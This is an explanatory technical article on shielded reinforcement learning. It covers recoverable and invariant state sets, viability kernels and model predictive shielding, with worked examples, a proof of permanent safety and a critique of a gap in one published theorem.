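# Permanent safety from recoverable states: guarantees for shielded reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems

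## Shields, learned policies and the claim of permanent safety

Shielding is a method for keeping a machine safe when no one can guarantee that its control software will do so. That software is usually a neural network that learned its task by trial and error. A second, much simpler program, the shield, checks each action the network proposes before the machine carries it out. If the action would lead to a state from which the machine could not safely recover, the shield substitutes a trusted action. Under the right conditions, a short proof shows that a shielded machine will always stay safe. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, but most of the difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

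### States, actions and policies

Control theory describes a machine by its state, a list of numbers that holds everything about the present that matters for the future. In cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart must balance a pole hinged to its top, the state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An action is whatever the controller can set, here the cart's acceleration. Time runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the action. The dynamics are the function f that turns a state and an action into the next state:

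x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, so that u(t) = π(x(t)). Once the policy is fixed, the starting state x(0) determines every later state, and the infinite sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … is called the trajectory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses dynamics of exactly this form. Control engineers often need a more complicated model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives f a third input for disturbances such as a gust of wind, and allows for a controller that receives only noisy measurements of the state. The claim of permanent safety was originally made for the simpler equation above.

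Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy (for a neural network, its weights) to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Model-free methods need no formula for f, because the agent learns from the results of its actions, usually in a simulator. Bastani's cart-pole policy was a small network with 200 hidden units. Its task was to drive the cart to the right at a set speed, and the pole had to stay within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) of upright.

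### Why a penalty for collisions is not enough

Penalizing such a policy for every collision makes it safer, often much safer, but cannot guarantee that it will never collide.

One reason is that training maximises an average. Suppose a collision loses 100 points, a short cut gains 1 point, and the short cut ends in a collision once in a thousand trips. The expected loss from collisions is a tenth of a point per trip, so the best policy by this measure takes the short cut. With a larger penalty, the best policy accepts only smaller risks, but it still accepts some. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, includes a simulation in which this happens. A drone has to deliver a package among buildings, and in each cell of the map the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course. Without a shield, and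 with a penalty for crashes, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

Another reason is that an agent learns about collisions by having them. In a second simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a rival drone tries to ram the one that is learning. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid it and reached about the same reward as a shielded drone, but it accumulated violations along the way. The shielded drone had none and converged in a fraction of the time. Crashes during training do no harm if they all happen in a simulator, but the finished policy may still be unsafe. Training visits only some of the states that the machine may later meet, and good behaviour in those does not prove that it will behave well in the others. Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement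 learning in their table of learning methods and the guarantees they provide.

Constrained reinforcement learning is a more careful approach that assigns violations a cost separate from the reward and requires the expected total cost to be at most d. If each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the policy can collide once in a hundred runs on average and still meet the constraint. Setting d to zero would forbid collisions in theory, but Bastani points out that these methods typically do not guarantee safety.

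### Staying out of trouble and getting somewhere

Safety here depends on a chosen set of safe states, in which nothing bad is happening now. The system is safe if it never reaches a state outside this set, meaning that x(t) is in the set for every permitted starting state x(0) and every t ≥ 0.

Computer scientists have long distinguished requirements of this kind from requirements to achieve something. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) traces the distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work and makes it exact. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happen. No finite record can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. The paper proves that every property is the combination of a safety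 property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without hitting anything" combines "never hit anything" with "eventually deliver the parcel".

A robot that never moves is perfectly safe, provided that nothing runs into it. One version of the shield in Bastani's experiments came close to this. It could not bring the moving cart-pole back to rest, so it had to keep the system close to balance. This version scored 100 percent for safety but moved the cart the shortest distance of all the controllers tested.

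A progress requirement with a deadline counts as a safety property, because its failure can be observed once the deadline passes. For example, a robot that never moves violates "reach the target within 30 minutes". The guarantee for shields is simpler and only ensures that the system avoids bad states. Progress depends on the learned policy, and the guarantee does not ensure it.

### A thousand steps and every step

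A controller that acts fifty times a second takes 1,000 steps in twenty seconds. If the machine it controls has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, the machine will survive those twenty seconds about 999 times in 1,000. Over ten million steps, which take a little over two days, it will almost certainly fail.

Learned policies can also fail over long runs because they were trained only on short ones. Bastani trained the cart-pole policy on runs of 200 steps, and it was perfectly safe over runs of that length. Over runs of 1,000 steps, its safety score fell to essentially zero, while the shielded policy stayed at 100 percent. The zero is slightly odd because the paper defines the score as the share of visited states that are safe, so the first 200 steps of each run should still have counted. It would fit better if the score measured the share of whole runs without a failure.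 Either way, the shielded policy was clearly safer over the longer runs. But its 100 percent comes from 100 random runs of limited length, and no number of such runs can establish permanent safety without a separate argument.

A state can be safe now even when failure can no longer be avoided, as when a car is one metre from the edge of a cliff and travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car and a cliff to show that braking must begin long before any sensor could detect that something is wrong. A shield that looked only for bad states would step in too late. It has to check whether a way out will still exist after the proposed action, and the states that have one are called recoverable states.

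### Where the shield sits

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield in the control loop. In preemptive shielding, the shield acts before the policy chooses and gives it a list of safe actions, from which it must pick. In post-posed shielding, the shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Later authors call these pre-shielding and post-shielding.

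Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after every switch. The learner must minimise energy use without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still safe, but three seconds of inflow at the full rate with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill it before the valve could close again. If the valve is shut at that level, a preemptive shield gives the learner only the option "closed". A post-posed shield lets the learner choose, and sends "closed" to the valve if the choice is "open".

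The two arrangements suit different learners. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding simple. Where no such version exists, post-shielding is easier to fit, since it only overwrites the learner's chosen action. It also works on a policy that has already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. During training, however, overwriting actions can slow exploration and obscure the link between an action and its reward, because the reward followed from an action that the learner did not choose.

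Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign reward when the shield replaces an unsafe action. One punishes the learner for proposing the action, and the other credits the proposed action with the reward its replacement earned. Punishment gives the learner a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them. Crediting the proposed action gives the learner no such reason, so with either method the shield has to stay on after training.

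The usual permanent guarantee applies to a post-posed shield. Bastani's version, model predictive shielding, simulates the learned policy's proposed action and allows it only if a trusted backup policy could still return the system to safety from the resulting state.

### From Simplex to shields

The arrangement is older than its use in machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described Simplex, a design for factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to upgrade their software. In one anecdote, a line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the code had brought the whole line down. Simplex lets new control software run beside a trusted safety unit that can take over. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while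 audience members rewrote its control software and added any bugs they liked, and their changes could improve the control but not worsen it.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the principle with a sorting program. The program runs a fast routine that nobody can verify and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, it falls back on a slow routine that has been proved correct. In control, often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct, but one can tell whether the simple controller could still handle the state it leads to. If it might not, Simplex rejects the command; otherwise it allows the command, even though the command may be wrong. Simplex thus already uses the idea of a recoverable state. Sha's example from service is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller should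 keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup.

The word "shield" came from a different group of researchers, who build programs automatically from logical specifications. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed generating a shield from a specification and attaching it to a finished system. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper, and Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme using a theorem prover. Simplex researchers were also considering learned controllers, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017)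 argues that such safeguards matter more as controllers come to rely on unverified machine learning.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance, over every state of a simplified finite model. Bastani objected that checking every state can take exponentially more work as the number of state variables grows, and that a robot in new surroundings would have to start over. Bastani's method therefore runs its simulation on the spot and checks only the state the robot is in. In the 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues reported shields for environments with billions of states, but warned that real applications may demand far more.

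### The claim and its premises

The central claim is that if a system starts in a recoverable state, and a shield checks every action against a backup policy that can still rescue the system, then the system never enters a bad state, whatever the learned policy proposes. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) states that its method "ensures safety for an infinite horizon from any recoverable state".

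The claim rests on six premises.

1. The start is recoverable. A shield that someone switches on in a car already skidding towards a wall guarantees nothing. Bastani assumes rather more, namely that the system starts in a state the backup policy can hold for good.
2. The backup policy has somewhere to stay forever. A parked robot qualifies. A hovering quadcopter qualifies in the equations, and in the air only until its battery runs down.
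3. The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
4. The shield's model of the environment is accurate, including the obstacles and the other agents in it. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee is always relative to this model.
5. The observations are correct. The shield has to know which state the system is in before it can work out what comes next.
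6. The check finishes, and the action reaches the machine, in time. A partial remedy exists for slow checks: Bastani allows a time limit, after which the shield treats the proposed action as unsafe.

Sha's account of Simplex adds the engineering requirement that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the trusted part.

None of the six premises concerns the quality of the learned policy. The guarantee would hold even if the network were replaced with a random number generator, though the machine would do little useful work. But several of the premises are false for most real machines, and recent work gives up some certainty to do without them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, the shield learns the dynamics from data and accepts states from which the backup policy will succeed with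 high probability.

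## Safe, invariant and recoverable states

Whether a shield can keep a system safe forever depends on which state the system starts in and which states the backup policy can take it to. We can define all the relevant sets of states using the example of a car driving straight at a wall.

### A car and a wall

The wall spans the whole road, and the driver can change the car's speed but cannot steer or reverse. The state therefore consists of the gap d between the car and the wall, in metres, and the car's speed v, in metres per second. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s each second. Under full braking from speed v, the car stops after v/5 seconds and covers v²/10 metres. From 20 m/s, it takes 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop.

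The car can stop with 10 metres to spare if the wall is 50 metres away. At 30 metres, it has not crashed yet, but a crash is certain, because even after two seconds of full braking it reaches the wall at 10 m/s.

The *safe set*, S, contains the states in which nothing bad is happening now. For the car, these are the states with d > 0, so S includes the car at both 50 metres and 30 metres.

A set is *invariant* under a given policy if the system never leaves it once inside. Schoellig and colleagues call this forward invariance. Control invariance is weaker and requires only that every state in the set has some permitted action that keeps the system inside. The car's safe set has neither property, because it includes a state, 20 m/s at 30 metres, from which no driver can prevent a crash. An invariant set may also be unsafe. For example, the set of wrecks is invariant because a wrecked car stays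 wrecked.

The *terminal set*, T, is an invariant set of safe states in which the backup policy can keep the system forever. For the car, T contains the states with v = 0 and d > 0, and the backup policy holds the brakes on.

A state x is *recoverable* if the backup policy, starting from x(0) = x, reaches T within N steps and passes only through safe states on the way. Formally, x(t) must be in T for some t ≤ N, with x(0), …, x(t) all in S. The number N is the recovery horizon, and R(N) is the set of recoverable states. (Bastani stops the count at N − 1, but the difference is unimportant.) If the backup policy is full braking and the horizon is long enough, the car's state is recoverable exactly when d > v²/10.

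The *viability kernel*, K, is the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system safe forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that a system starting from any state outside K fails within a finite time.

Researchers in robot motion often describe the states outside K instead. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the robot follows. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) works out the case of a point mass with a maximum deceleration of 1, which needs v²/2 units of distance to stop from speed v. The region is no larger than the obstacle at zero speed, and it grows with the square of the speed. Its shape can also differ greatly from the obstacle's. In LaValle's example, a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the plane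 cannot avoid a collision once inside, the region includes every state in the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering.

### How the sets nest

The sets fit inside one another:

T ⊆ R(N) ⊆ R(N+1) ⊆ K ⊆ S

A state in T is recoverable in zero steps. A state recoverable within N steps is also recoverable within N + 1. From any recoverable state, the backup policy is a controller that keeps the system safe until it reaches T and forever after, so the state is in K. K lies within S because no controller can keep a system safe if it starts in an unsafe state.

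R(N) is also invariant under the backup policy. If the backup needs t steps to reach T from one state, it needs t − 1 from the next, and once in T it stays there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the continuous-time version of this result in a comparison of three kinds of shield. With a horizon of zero, the recoverable set is just the terminal set, and a longer horizon enlarges it.

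For the car, the horizon limits the speeds that count as recoverable. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second and full braking slows the car by 0.5 m/s per step. A horizon of 30 steps then covers speeds up to 15 m/s. A car doing 20 m/s needs 40 steps to stop, so it is not in R(30) even if the wall is a kilometre away, but it is in R(40) if the gap is more than 40 metres.

Recoverability depends just as much on the backup policy. A policy that brakes gently for the passengers' comfort, at 2.5 m/s², needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Under that policy the car 50 metres from the wall is not recoverable, although it is in K and harder braking would save it. An unrecoverable state is therefore one from which this backup policy cannot bring the car to safety within this horizon, though a different policy or a longer horizon might.

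Even a perfect backup policy may have a recoverable set smaller than K, because a system can stay safe without ever reaching T. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a robot that cannot reach a target set because the path is full of obstacles, but can still avoid failure forever.

Kim and colleagues simulate a robot moving at 2 m/s near a disc-shaped obstacle. The ordinary controller follows a line on one side of the disc, and the backup policy heads for a line on the other side. Two of the three shields accept a state only if switching to the backup immediately or almost immediately would be safe, so they reject many states from which the robot could safely have switched later.

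In Bastani's design, the part of the backup policy that drives the system to T can be a neural network. Bastani trains it from states that the learned policy reaches and rewards it for reaching a safe equilibrium. Nobody has to prove that this network works, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. Poor training makes R(N) smaller, so the shield overrides the learned policy more often. Without a recovery policy, R(N) is no larger than T.

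### Finding the largest set on a grid

If the number of states is finite, a computer can find K exactly. It starts with a list of all the safe states and deletes each one that has no action leading to a state still on the list. Each deletion may leave other states without such an action, so the computer makes further passes until a pass deletes nothing. In symbols, K(0) = S, and K(i+1) is the set of states x in K(i) for which f(x, u) is in K(i) for some action u.

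In a coarse version of the car example, the speed is a whole number from 0 to 4 and the gap is a whole number of cells from 0 to 6, which gives 35 states. At each step the driver lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, within those limits. The car then moves forward by the new speed, and crashes if that is more than the gap. The table shows the pass in which the algorithm deletes each state.

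| Speed | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | kept |

The first pass deletes the six states in which the car hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes. At speed 3 and gap 1, for example, braking reduces the speed to 2, which is still more than the gap. At speed 3 and gap 2, the car survives the next step, but braking takes it to speed 2 and gap 0, which the first pass deleted, so the second pass deletes this state. The third pass deletes speed 4 and gap 5, from which braking leads to speed 3 and gap 2. A fourth pass deletes nothing, and 25 states remain. The smallest gaps left at speeds 1, 2, 3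 and 4 are 0, 1, 3 and 6.

The same computation can record which actions are safe in each surviving state. The algorithm in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) removes state-action pairs that lead out of the current set of states, then removes states that have no pairs left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The remaining pairs list the permitted actions that a preemptive shield needs.

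Wind or another vehicle may also affect what happens next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a safety game, in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then determines the result. States are removed in repeated passes unless the agent has an action that leads to a remaining state whatever the environment does. The states that are never removed form the *winning region*. In the article's drone example, wind can turn a move north or east from one cell into a collision with the same building, so that cell is removed in the first pass. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines the viability kernel by requiring a policy that avoids failure under any adversarial disturbance. When the dynamics are deterministic, each action has only one possible result, and the winning region is K as defined above.

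The time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of k variables into m intervals gives m^k cells. With 100 intervals per variable, the car has 10,000 cells, the cart-pole has 100 million, and a quadcopter with twelve state variables has 10²⁴. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same exponential growth for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard method in control theory for computing the largest safe set on a grid.

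Using fewer intervals does not always work. A cell contains infinitely many states, so a sound algorithm must delete it if no single action keeps all of those states out of the deleted cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the state circles a round obstacle forever and never touches it. On a square grid with cells one unit wide, every cell near the obstacle contains some state that moves into a deleted cell, so deletion spreads outwards until no cell is left. In polar coordinates, where the radius of each orbit stays constant, the algorithm deletes only the cells that overlap the obstacle.

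The same problem arose with the cart-pole. The safety requirement concerned only the pole, so the grid could leave out the cart's position and velocity and cover just the pole's angle and angular velocity. A 20 by 20 grid had no safe cells, but a 30 by 30 grid gave a usable shield.

A bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion needs a far finer grid, although its only continuous variables are position and velocity. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a computation that used 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds. Replacing position with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, reduced this to 1,300 cells and 5 seconds. The method is approximate because it simulates only a sample of states from each cell, so it can miss a rare move into danger. The paper therefore also reports testing each finished shield in 10,000 simulated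 runs with no violations, which is good evidence of safety but weaker than a proof.

LaValle concludes that there is not yet a practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision. A shield that simulates a backup policy avoids this problem by checking only whether the state is in R(N), but someone must first supply a terminal set.

### Building a terminal set

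The terminal set can be small, because the simulated recovery steps extend the region in which the shield can guarantee safety. The simplest choice is a set of safe equilibria. A safe equilibrium is a safe state x with an action u such that f(x, u) = x, so the system stays at x. Bastani's examples include a walking robot standing upright and a swimming robot treading water. Any set of safe equilibria is invariant if the backup policy picks such an action in each state.

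Stopping does not guarantee a robot's safety when other things move. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, an obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps along it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. It would hit a robot parked in the corridor, so the terminal set consists of a side pocket and the goal region, and the backup policy drives the robot to the pocket. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that permanent safety is not possible in general among moving obstacles, though its method achieves it in two special cases.

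An invariant set need not consist of equilibria. An ordinary aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but in a level turn at constant speed and bank angle it keeps flying round the same circle. The states along that circle, each with the matching heading, speed and bank, form an invariant set. They are safe if the circle stays clear of terrain and traffic. The circle's radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 50 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 440 metres, so the plane needs a clear space nearly 900 metres across. The orbits around the round obstacle in the 2024 paper by Brorholt and colleagues are likewise invariant because the state keeps moving at a constant distance from the centre.

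The cart-pole needs a different construction because its equilibrium is unstable. A perfectly upright, motionless pole stays upright in the equations, but the slightest disturbance makes it fall. Bastani therefore uses a region around the equilibrium in which a feedback controller can keep the pole up.

The controller is a linear quadratic regulator. Its design approximates the dynamics near the equilibrium with linear equations and assigns a quadratic cost to deviations from equilibrium and to control effort. The regulator sets the action to a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights that minimise the total future cost. From state x, this minimum cost is V(x) = x'Px, where P is a matrix and x' is x written as a row. V falls as the linear approximation approaches equilibrium, but in the true dynamics it reliably falls only near the equilibrium.

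Let F(x) be the next state under the regulator. The states with V(x) ≤ ε form a level set, which is an ellipse in two dimensions. If V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) everywhere in this set, then V never rises above ε, so a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If the whole set is also safe, it can serve as a terminal set. The task is to find a large ε for which both conditions hold.

Bastani does this by looking for a function λ(x) ≥ 0 such that, for every x,

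V(x) − V(F(x)) + λ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0

Inside the level set, V(x) − ε is zero or negative, so the term with λ is too, and V(x) − V(F(x)) must be at least zero. Outside the set, that term can offset a rise in V, which is harmless there. A second inequality of the same form ensures that the level set contains only safe states.

Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general. A sum of squares, such as (x − y)² + y⁴, cannot be negative, and semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, can search efficiently for a way to write a polynomial in this form. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the search may certify an ε below the true limit, but it will not certify one above it.

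Suppose a system has one variable and the regulator gives F(x) = 0.5x + x³. We can build a certificate with V(x) = x². The system moves inwards from x = 0.6 to 0.516, but outwards from 0.8 to 0.912, and the boundary between the two behaviours is at x² = 0.5. We set ε = 0.5 and λ(x) = 1.5x² + x⁴, which is never negative because it is a sum of squares. The left side of the inequality is then zero for every x, so the certificate holds exactly.

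The cart-pole's equations contain sines and cosines, so Bastani replaced them with a degree-5 polynomial approximation around the upright position. The certificate applies to the approximation. Bastani acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee does not carry over to the original equations, and relies on the approximation being very accurate. A proof for the original equations would also need a bound on the approximation error.

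### A gap in the nearest-equilibrium argument

A single level set would keep the cart near one position. The cart-pole can balance with the cart anywhere, and its dynamics are the same everywhere, so Bastani places a copy of the level set, G(z), at every equilibrium z. The terminal set is the union of these copies, and in each state the backup policy uses the regulator for the nearest equilibrium in Euclidean distance. Bastani states a theorem that this controller is safe from every state in the union.

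The proof assumes that the current state lies in G(z) for the nearest equilibrium z. But a state in the union is only known to lie in G(z) for some equilibrium z, which may not be the nearest.

A system with two variables, position and velocity, shows the difference. Suppose it can rest at any position, and let P = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. For a state that differs from an equilibrium by a in position and b in velocity, V = a² + 2ab + 2b². Let each G(z) contain the states with V ≤ 1.5 about z. The state (0, 1) is at position 0 and moving right at speed 1. Its nearest equilibrium is rest at position 0, and V about that point is 2, so the state is outside that equilibrium's set. About rest at position 1, a = −1 and b = 1, which gives V = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The state is therefore in the set of this second equilibrium, and so in the union.

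This makes physical sense because an object moving right can stop more easily a little further ahead than at its current position. The same mismatch occurs at every speed between about 0.87 and 1.22.

The example does not show that the controller fails. The matrix P comes from a continuous-time regulator for a frictionless cart of unit mass, which applies a force of −(0.5a + b). If the controller always re-centres on the cart's current position, a is always zero and the force opposes the motion, so the cart slows down and never leaves the union. The cart-pole is harder to judge, because slowing the cart also tips the pole. Bastani's experiments re-centred on the cart's current position, and the shielded policy stayed safe in all the runs. The published argument does not prove the theorem for the cart-pole, though the theorem may well be true there.

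One way to fix the proof is to choose an equilibrium z whose set contains the state and keep using z's regulator until the learned policy takes over again. It is then enough for that one set to be invariant. Checking at the start that the state lies in its nearest equilibrium's set would not fix the proof, because a different equilibrium may be nearest one step later.

Another option is to re-centre at every step on the equilibrium with the lowest V instead of the nearest one. If a state is in the union, its lowest V is at most ε, and the regulator for that equilibrium does not increase V. The next state is therefore also in the union, and the same argument applies to every later step.

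The gap affects only this way of building a terminal set. Bastani's main theorem, about the shield, assumes a backup policy known to be safe throughout T, so it would also apply to a terminal set built with either remedy or made up only of states of rest.

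## The switching rule and why it works forever

A shield with a backup policy and a terminal set also needs a rule for choosing which policy acts at each step. Bastani's rule, model predictive shielding, can be written in about twenty lines of pseudocode, and a one-paragraph proof shows that it keeps the system safe.

### One step of the shield

In state x, the shield does the following.

1. It computes the learned policy's action and the state that would follow, x' = f(x, π(x)).
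2. It simulates the backup policy from x'. At each simulated state it checks whether the state is in the terminal set T and, if not, whether it is in the safe set S.
3. If the simulation reaches T and has met only safe states on the way, the machine carries out the learned policy's action.
4. If the simulation meets an unsafe state, or runs out of steps before it reaches T, the machine carries out the backup policy's action for x.

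The shield then repeats the procedure from the new state. It checks whether x' is recoverable but not whether the current state x is, and it uses the backup's action in step 4 without checking it first. The proof shows that neither check is necessary.

The learned policy gets control back as soon as one of its actions passes. In Bastani's example of a running robot, the backup may slow the robot down for a few steps without stopping it. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) applies the same test to a whole planned sequence of actions, but once one action fails, the backup takes over for the rest of the plan.

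### The car in half-second steps

The car from the previous section approaches the wall at 20 m/s. Its backup policy is full braking at 5 m/s², and T contains the states in which the car is stopped short of the wall. Each step lasts half a second, so full braking lowers the speed by 2.5 m/s per step. Suppose the learned policy always proposes to hold the current speed.

At 52 metres from the wall, holding 20 m/s for one more step would leave a gap of 42 metres. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so the simulated car stops 2 metres short of the wall and the shield accepts the action. At 45 metres, the same action would leave only 35 metres, so the shield rejects it. The shield also rejects it in the borderline case of exactly 50 metres, because the simulated car would come to rest against the wall and S requires a gap greater than zero.

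The table follows the car from 62 metres.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap after holding speed (m) | Distance then needed to stop (m) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20 | 62 | 52 | 40 | hold |
| 0.5 | 20 | 52 | 42 | 40 | hold |
| 1.0 | 20 | 42 | 32 | 40 | brake |
| 1.5 | 17.5 | 32.6 | 23.9 | 30.6 | brake |
| 2.0 | 15 | 24.5 | 17 | 22.5 | brake |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.6 | 11.4 | 15.6 | brake |
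| 3.0 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 10 | brake |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 | brake |
| 4.0 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | brake |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | hold |
| 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | brake |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | hold |

From 1.0 to 4.5 seconds, the gap to the wall stays 2 metres longer than the car's stopping distance. At 20 m/s, the car would cover those 2 metres in a tenth of a second. Once it has slowed to 2.5 m/s, covering them would take more than a full step, so the learned policy briefly gets control back before the car stops 75 centimetres from the wall.

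Stopping from 20 m/s takes eight steps, so the shield has to examine nine states, including the one before braking begins. The loop in Bastani's pseudocode examines N states, so N has to be 9 for this car. With N = 8, the loop would simulate the eighth braking step, end without examining the result, and report the starting state as unrecoverable. (In the definition of R(N) used here, N counts steps, so N = 8 is enough.) The paper makes a similar off-by-one error when it describes a shield without a recovery policy as having a horizon of zero. With N = 0, the printed loop examines no states and rejects every action. The loop accepts exactly the states in T when N = 1.

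### The proof

The theorem states that if x(0) is recoverable and the other premises hold, the shielded system is safe at every later step. Bastani assumes that x(0) is in T, but a recoverable x(0) is enough for the proof. The proof shows by induction that every state the system visits is recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

The induction begins with x(0), which is recoverable by assumption. Nothing in the algorithm makes it so.

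Now suppose the system is in a recoverable state x(t) and the shield accepts the learned policy's action, which leads to x'. The shield accepts the action only if a simulation from x' reaches T safely, so x(t+1) = x' is recoverable. This is the only step of the proof that involves the learned policy, and it relies only on the fact that this action passed the check.

If the shield instead refuses, the system never goes to x', so it does not matter whether x' is recoverable. Since x(t) is recoverable, the backup's action either takes the system one step further along a safe path to T or, if the system is already in T, keeps it there because T is invariant. Either way, x(t+1) is recoverable, which completes the induction.

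The refused case shows why the shield can use the backup's action without checking it. In the table, the car first brakes at 1.0 seconds. This braking is guaranteed to work by the simulation the shield ran at 0.5 seconds, when it accepted the state the car is now in.

When the shield refuses an action, the proof also works with any replacement that leads to a recoverable state, not just the backup's action. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) therefore have a planner search for a sequence of actions that earns more reward than the backup's and passes only through recoverable states. If the planner finds none, the shield uses the backup's action, which the proof guarantees to exist.

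Planners for automated cars rely on the same induction, but they store the escape route. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. In each planning cycle, the planner searches for a trajectory that will leave a fail-safe manoeuvre available in the next cycle. If it cannot find one, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory verified in the previous cycle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses this scheme for a car whose view is partly blocked. It assumes that the planner either calculates the region other road users could reach exactly or overestimates it.

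These planners find the trajectory by search and have to store it, because a search that succeeded in one cycle may fail in the next. Bastani's shield doesn't have to store the trajectory because its fixed backup policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so with deterministic dynamics it retraces the simulated path.

### Why a finite simulation is enough

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out that a robot cannot check infinitely many future steps one by one, and that invariant sets make this unnecessary. In model predictive shielding, the simulation covers the steps until the system reaches T. The invariance of T, proved in advance, covers all later steps.

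A finite simulation without a terminal set would not be enough. Suppose the car's shield checked only that the car would not collide during the first two seconds of braking. From 20 m/s, the car covers 30 metres in that time, so the shield would accept a state 31 metres from the wall. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 9.5 m/s. A four-second check would work for this car, but only because the car has stopped by then, so the check amounts to requiring that it reach T.

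Control engineers call the underlying property recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller has a valid escape plan at one step, it will have one at the next. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that checking for a finite path to a safe state ensures this property without computing the largest invariant set.

The path can also end with the car still moving, which is useful on a motorway, where stopping in a lane is hardly safe. In *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks the driving decisions of a language model, the car can engage an adaptive cruise controller at the end of the planned stretch, one that its designers have proved correct.

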